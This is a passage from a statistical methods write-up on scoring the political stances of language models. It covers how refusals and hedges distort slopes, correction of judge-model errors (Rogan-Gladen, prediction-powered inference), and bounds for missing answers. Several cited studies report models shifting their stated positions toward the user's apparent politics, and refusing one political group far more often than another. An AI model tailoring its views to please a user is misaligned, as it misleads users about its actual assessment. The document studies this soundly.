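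On climate change, this second effect makes the slope larger instead of smaller. Gemma refused about half the time when users were sceptical of climate science, but hardly ever with anyone else. Its answers to the strongest sceptics still averaged 9.47, close to the scientific consensus at 10. Scoring refusals at 5 lowers its average for sceptics to about 7.5 and raises its slope from 0.20 to 0.69. Its replies to sceptics then appear much closer to their own view, although most either gave the consensus or took no position.

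A slope can stay almost the same when refusals are scored differently, yet reflect something else. Grok's slope on Catalan independence is 0.46 with refusals left out and 0.47 with refusals scored at 5. Its answers leaned unionist for every group, averaging 1.38 for strongly unionist users and 2.07 for strongly pro-independence users. But it answered the strongly unionist users 56% of the time and the strongly pro-independence users only 5% of the time. Scoring refusals at 5 raises the averages to about 3 and just under 5, and most of the difference between them comes from how often Grok answered each group rather than from the content of its answers.

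The choice of rule also affects comparisons between releases. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, with GPT-5.5 as the only judge. Grok 3 took a position in 100 of 750 replies and Grok 4.3 in 150. The first row of the next table gives Timoneda's averages, and the other two rows are calculated from the published averages for each group of users.

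| How the average is calculated | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies, refusals scored at 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 | −0.38 |
| Answers only | 5.74 | 3.58 | −2.16 |
| Answers only, equal weight for each group of users | 4.05 | 3.47 | −0.58 |

Scoring refusals at 5 makes the change look small because most replies in both releases were refusals. Leaving refusals out makes the change look large, partly because 78 of Grok 3's 100 answers went to liberal users, compared with 66 of Grok 4.3's 150. The last row removes that imbalance by averaging the scores of the four groups that both releases answered. That average is less reliable than it looks because Grok 3 gave strongly conservative users only two answers.

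The main change is that Grok 4.3 largely stopped agreeing with liberal users, which none of the three averages shows. Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.24, while Grok 4.3's averaged 4.41. For moderately conservative users, the average rose from 1.90 to 3.58. A researcher needs the results for each group, and the number of answers behind them, to see the change.

### One model's results under four rules

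Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also used several rules to recalculate the gap between a model's average stance, on a five-point scale, when the user's biography included "liberal" and when it included "conservative". Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of the prompts at first, and 12% still had no usable reply after the researchers asked again.

| Replies included | Gap between liberal and conservative users |
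|---|---|
| All usable replies, including those from later attempts | 0.615 |
| Only questions answered for otherwise identical liberal, neutral and conservative users | 0.580 |
| All replies, with non-answers scored as neutral | 0.551 |
| Only replies that came from asking again | 0.472 |

The model adapts to the user under all four rules, but this conclusion depends on what the missing replies would have said. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues calculate that the gap would be −0.045 if every missing reply had counted against it as strongly as the scale allows, so even the gap's direction is uncertain. Neutral scoring shrinks the gap by about a tenth, roughly as expected when 12% of replies are missing. The last row suggests that replies obtained by asking again differ from the rest. They may concern different questions, such as those about abortion, or the model may adapt less to the user when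 it is less likely to answer.

Even after repeated attempts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with a biography. Most of its other replies were overviews of the issue with no rating, and allowing ten times as many tokens did not help. Non-answers were more common for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). The gap was 1.06 across all usable replies but 0.90 across only the questions that Gemini had answered for comparable users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues decided they could not correct for the uneven rate of non-answers, so they left Gemini out of this part of the study.

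## Correcting and bounding the score

If human coders label a sample of the replies, a researcher can estimate how often a classifier makes each kind of error and correct the results for the average effect of those errors. Coders cannot tell what position a model would have taken when its reply takes none, so for non-answers a researcher can only work out how much the missing positions might change the results.

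### Correcting a reported rate

The standard correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The method suits any tool that sorts replies into two groups.

The formula needs two properties of the tool. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of all other replies that the tool rightly leaves unflagged. The tool's flags consist of the true cases it catches and its false alarms, so

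reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The keyword detector that Quan and colleagues tested on requests for toxins classified 28.5% of replies as refusals, with a sensitivity of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. The formula gives (0.285 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.564 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.47, which matches the coders' rate. The match is guaranteed because both error rates come from the same 200 replies as the 28.5%. The correction becomes useful on replies that nobody has coded. If the detector flagged 14% of another 10,000 replies of the same kind, the corrected rate would be about 19%.

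The uncorrected rate is too high when refusals are rare and too low when they are common. Lee and colleagues show that misses and false alarms balance when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 8% for the keyword detector. With these error rates, the detector would report 4.8% for a model that refuses 2% of requests and 54% for one that refuses 95%, so a gap of 93 points would shrink to 49. Such extremes do occur in Quan and colleagues' main results, which rely on a fine-tuned judge and show 20 of the 32 models refusing fewer than 5% of the prompts and 5 refusing more than 90%.

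A better classifier needs less correction, but the same pattern holds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge model decided whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is about 20%. Where the raw rate was close to 20%, the correction changed it by less than one percentage point. The correction would lower a raw rate of 5%, at the low end of the study's results, to about 2%.

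### How many replies to code

Correcting for errors makes an estimate less certain, because the researcher knows the error rates only from a sample. If the uncoded set is very large, the standard error that Lee and colleagues give simplifies to

standard error = √[(1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp) / m₀ + t² × se(1 − se) / m₁] / (se + sp − 1)

where t is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, m₁ is the number of coded refusals and m₀ is the number of other coded replies. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. The table applies the formula to the toxin study's 94 refusals and 106 other replies, as if each tool had then labelled a very large set with the same true refusal rate of 47%.

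| Source of the estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keyword detector, corrected | ±9.7 |
| Fine-tuned judge, corrected | ±5.2 |
| The coders' 200 labels alone | ±6.9 |

A researcher with a random sample of 200 coded replies would do better to ignore the keyword detector and report the coders' rate, but the fine-tuned judge makes the estimate more precise. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both labels must get at least about 85% of each right to improve on human coding alone, even at the most favourable true rate. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, though one was on an easier task.

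The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. Having few coded examples of one label can distort the corrected rate just as badly. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three coded titles that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

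No formula can correct the rate for a label that the tool never uses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no faults in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The reported rate was zero, so the corrected rate was zero or less. The same problem arises on a value questionnaire if the classifier has never labelled a reply as a hedge.

### Error rates borrowed from other models or topics

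Correcting a refusal rate on value questions with the toxin study's error rates can make it less accurate. In the attitude study by Kashif and colleagues, 17.5% of the explanations were refusals, but a keyword list that included "as an AI" would have flagged up to 28.6%, almost the same rate as in the toxin study. With the toxin study's error rates, the correction treats most errors as missed refusals and raises 28.6% to 47%. But most errors on these questions were false alarms, so the raw figure was already too high.

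Borrowing error rates from another model can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. Two judge models graded the answers. The next table shows the estimated difference, which is negative where Qwen appears more accurate.

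| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Using the same error rates for both models roughly doubled or tripled the weaker model's apparent advantage, and the 95% intervals excluded zero by a wide margin. But the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals then ran from about −64 to at least +35 points, which is too wide to be useful.

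Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before sharing error rates, but sharing them can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still made Qwen look better by 8.9 and 5.7 points. In a study of values, the risk is greatest when one model hedges with a stock disclaimer and another with balanced paragraphs. A classifier will probably recognise one kind of hedge more easily, so each model then needs its own coded sample.

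### Correcting several labels at once

With more than two labels, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. Each row of the invented matrix below shows how a classifier labels replies of one true type.

| True type | Labelled answer | Labelled hedge | Labelled refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Hedge | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Refusal | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the classifier reports 46% answers, 38% hedges and 16% refusals. Let a, h and r be the true shares. Each column of the table then gives an equation:

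- 0.90a + 0.20h = 0.46
- 0.05a + 0.70h + 0.10r = 0.38
- 0.05a + 0.10h + 0.90r = 0.16

The solution is 40% answers, 50% hedges and 10% refusals. The researcher can find it by multiplying the reported shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix. The equations have no unique solution if the classifier assigns its labels in the same proportions to two types of reply, such as hedges and refusals.

More labels require more coding. A five-point scale with separate labels for hedges and refusals has seven labels, each with six error rates to estimate, or 42 in all. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge biased towards the middle of a six-point scale, with 1,000 items to score and 200 coded ones. In the fourth category, which had 250 items, the judge's counts averaged 312 over ten runs and the corrected counts averaged 265. In the third, which had 300, the judge's counts averaged 322 and the corrected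 counts 280, so the error was almost as large but in the opposite direction. The corrected counts also varied far more from run to run than the judge's.

### Correcting an average score

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can correct an average without a confusion matrix. Its basic estimator is

corrected average = judge's average over all replies + average of (human score − judge's score) over the coded replies

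If a judge's scores average 6.2 over 5,000 answers and coders score a random 200 of them 0.5 points higher than the judge did, the corrected average is 6.7.

The margin of error depends on how much the differences between coder and judge vary. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 points for these differences and 3 points for the human scores, and a very large uncoded set.

| Coded answers | Margin with the judge | Margin from the coded answers alone |
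|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.33 | ±0.83 |
| 100 | ±0.24 | ±0.59 |
| 200 | ±0.17 | ±0.42 |
| 400 | ±0.12 | ±0.29 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many coded answers. The margins are also calculated as if the answers were independent, but three answers from one conversation are not. When Timoneda accounted for this dependence, the probability of an effect as large as Grok's on gun control arising by chance (the p-value) rose from 0.001 to 0.022.

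With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the human scores do, and the correction then adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected average = human average in the coded sample + λ × (judge's average over all replies − judge's average in the coded sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method to detect that Gemma was better, but it estimated the difference at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

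Prediction-powered inference requires the coded replies to be representative of the whole set. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the share of refusals to differ between the coded sample and the whole set, but it assumes that the tool's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for judge models, because the judge and its prompt stay the same. Fiedler's results show that it can fail when the model being judged changes. A researcher who can draw a random sample from each model's replies doesn't need to rely on this assumption.

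Hedges misread as answers change both the total score and the number of answers, so each needs its own correction. Suppose a model gives 400 answers averaging 7 and 600 hedges, and a judge misreads 150 of the hedges as answers and scores each one 5. The judge then counts 550 answers totaling 3,550 points, an average of 6.45. Coders read a random 100 of the replies and find 38 answers totaling 268 points. The judge found 52 answers totaling 338 points in the same sample, so it overcounted by 14 answers and 70 points. Scaled up to all 1,000 replies, the overcount is 140 answers and 700 points. The corrected average is (3,550 − 700) / (550 − 140) = 6.95, close to the true 7.

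A random sample may contain few replies of the type the researcher most needs to check. Design-based supervised learning lets the researcher choose some replies for coding more often than others, as long as every reply has a known chance of selection. Each reply gets the value

judge's score + (human score − judge's score) / probability of selection

if a coder read it, and just the judge's score otherwise. If the researcher codes one in five of the judge's hedges and one in 50 of its other labels, the differences count five and 50 times respectively. The adjusted values can then go into an average or a regression, such as one that estimates how a score changes with the user's politics.

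The Rogan-Gladen correction needs the same weighting. If the toxin study had coded equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, the detector's sensitivity would have looked like 0.76 instead of 0.56.

All these methods move a score towards the coders' reading of the scale, which may differ from the study's intended definition. In Timoneda's pilot, for example, adjusting the judges' scores to close the half-point gap with the coder would replace the scoring guide's definition of "legal with limits" with the coder's. The pilot also contained no answers that favour a ban, so it provides no basis for adjusting the scores of such answers.

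### Bounds for replies without a position

Even with perfect labels, the researcher may want to know how much the result would differ if the model had answered every question. Worst-case bounds assume only that each missing answer would have been on the scale, here 0 to 10. For a model with 40 answers averaging 7 and 60 hedges, the overall average would be 2.8 if every missing answer were a 0, and 8.8 if every one were a 10. On this scale, the distance between the bounds is always ten times the share of non-answers.

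Timoneda applies the same method to the slope, which is how much a system's score rises with each step towards a more liberal user. The calculation scores refusals to liberal users as 0 and refusals to conservative users as 10, to weaken a positive slope as much as possible. The table shows the results for abortion, along with narrower bounds on the difference between the average scores for strongly liberal and strongly conservative users.

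| System | Slope | Worst-case bounds on the slope | Strongly liberal users answered | Strongly conservative users answered | Lee bounds on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.79 | 0.32 to 1.08 | 90% | 76% | 3.53 to 3.66 |
| DeepSeek | 1.53 | −2.04 to 2.76 | 26% | 16% | 7.77 to 8.39 |
| Grok | 0.73 | −2.27 to 2.56 | 24% | 14% | 3.32 to 4.61 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | −2.17 to 2.57 | 31% | 9% | 1.15 to 2.19 |
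| Claude | 0.30 | −2.55 to 2.59 | 5% | 35% | −0.43 to 4.57 |
| Gemma | None | −3.00 to 3.00 | 0% | 0% | None |

Only GPT's slope stays positive whatever the missing answers might have been. Gemma never answered, so its bounds run from −3 to 3, the full range the scale allows. Claude's bounds cover most of that range. DeepSeek's slope is almost twice GPT's, but its bounds include zero because it refused about three quarters of the time.

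The narrower bounds use a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. It adds the assumption that changing the user's politics in one direction can turn refusals into answers but never answers into refusals. The model would then have answered the more-answered group in every conversation where it answered the less-answered group. Only the extra answers in the more-answered group can distort the comparison.

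Nobody knows which answers are the extra ones, so the method calculates the difference twice, first removing the highest-scoring answers and then removing the lowest-scoring ones instead. Suppose a system answers 10 of 50 liberal users, with scores of 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10. It also answers 6 of 50 conservative users, with an average score of 4. The raw difference in average score is 3.8. Removing the four highest liberal scores reduces it to 2.8, and removing the four lowest raises it to 4.8.

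The method removes 40% of DeepSeek's answers to strongly liberal users, but DeepSeek's bounds are still narrow because those answers had similar scores. Claude answered strongly conservative users seven times as often as strongly liberal ones, so the method removes 86% of the conservative group's answers and can't determine whether the rest would differ from the liberal group's. For Claude, Timoneda relies on the difference in refusal rates instead.

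The added assumption is hard to verify. Timoneda supports it with the refusal rates, but these show only that one group received more answers overall. Because a model's replies vary between runs, it could still answer some conversations only for liberal users and others only for conservative ones. The bounds also apply only to conversations that the model would have answered for both groups. Under the assumption, these make up 76% of conversations for GPT but 16% for DeepSeek and 9% for Mistral. Finally, the bounds assume that the refusal labels are correct, so they do not account for the judges' mistakes.

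### Whether a non-answer hides a position

People who skip a survey question often still have an opinion, and bounds were designed for missing values of that kind, but a model that declines to answer may have no position. Gemma refused all 900 times it was asked about abortion, even under pressure, so a slope between −3 and 3 describes answers that may not exist. If so, the refusals are the result rather than missing data.

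The objection is right about studies of what users receive, which can report how often the model answers and what it says when it does, without any bounds. But many studies use the few questions a model answered to draw conclusions about what it would say in general, and those conclusions also cover the questions it didn't answer. Worst-case bounds show how little the data support such conclusions, whether or not the model has a hidden view. The missing answer can also be what the model would write if someone asked again or reworded the question, which researchers can observe. DeepSeek's model, for example, usually took a position on Catalan independence only when pressed.

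Lee bounds depend less on hidden positions, because they leave out conversations that the model would refuse for either group. They still assume that a conversation answered for one user would also get a definite answer if the user's politics were different. Because this assumption is about the model's behaviour, researchers can test it by running the conversation many times with each version of the user's politics.

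### What a study has to report

Readers can check a published value score only if the study provides four things:

1. **The rule or prompt that assigned the labels.** This includes the full phrase list or judge prompt, the judge's version, what the judge saw besides the reply, and how the program handled unreadable output.
2. **The share of each label for each model.** Hedges, refusals, owned midpoints and empty replies need separate figures.
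3. **A confusion matrix against human coders, with every label separate.** Goh and colleagues advise checking any refusal detector against human labels, whatever technique it uses. Totals are not enough, because errors can cancel out. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, but 8 were false positives and 16 false negatives, so its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. A study that compares models needs a matrix for each one, with the number of coded replies and confidence intervals for the error rates.
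4. **The score under at least two treatments of non-answers.** Leaving them out and scoring them at the midpoint are the easiest pair to compute. A study that corrects for classifier error should print the raw score as well.

If the error rates are high or differ between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

Timoneda provides the prompts, each system's refusal rates and the slopes under two treatments, but not a confusion matrix for the labels. A simple random sample would not be enough to produce one, because Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion and a sample of 200 of its replies would include only about 16 answers. Coding a larger share of the replies that either judge labelled as answers, with known selection probabilities, would give a more precise estimate of how many of them are really hedges.
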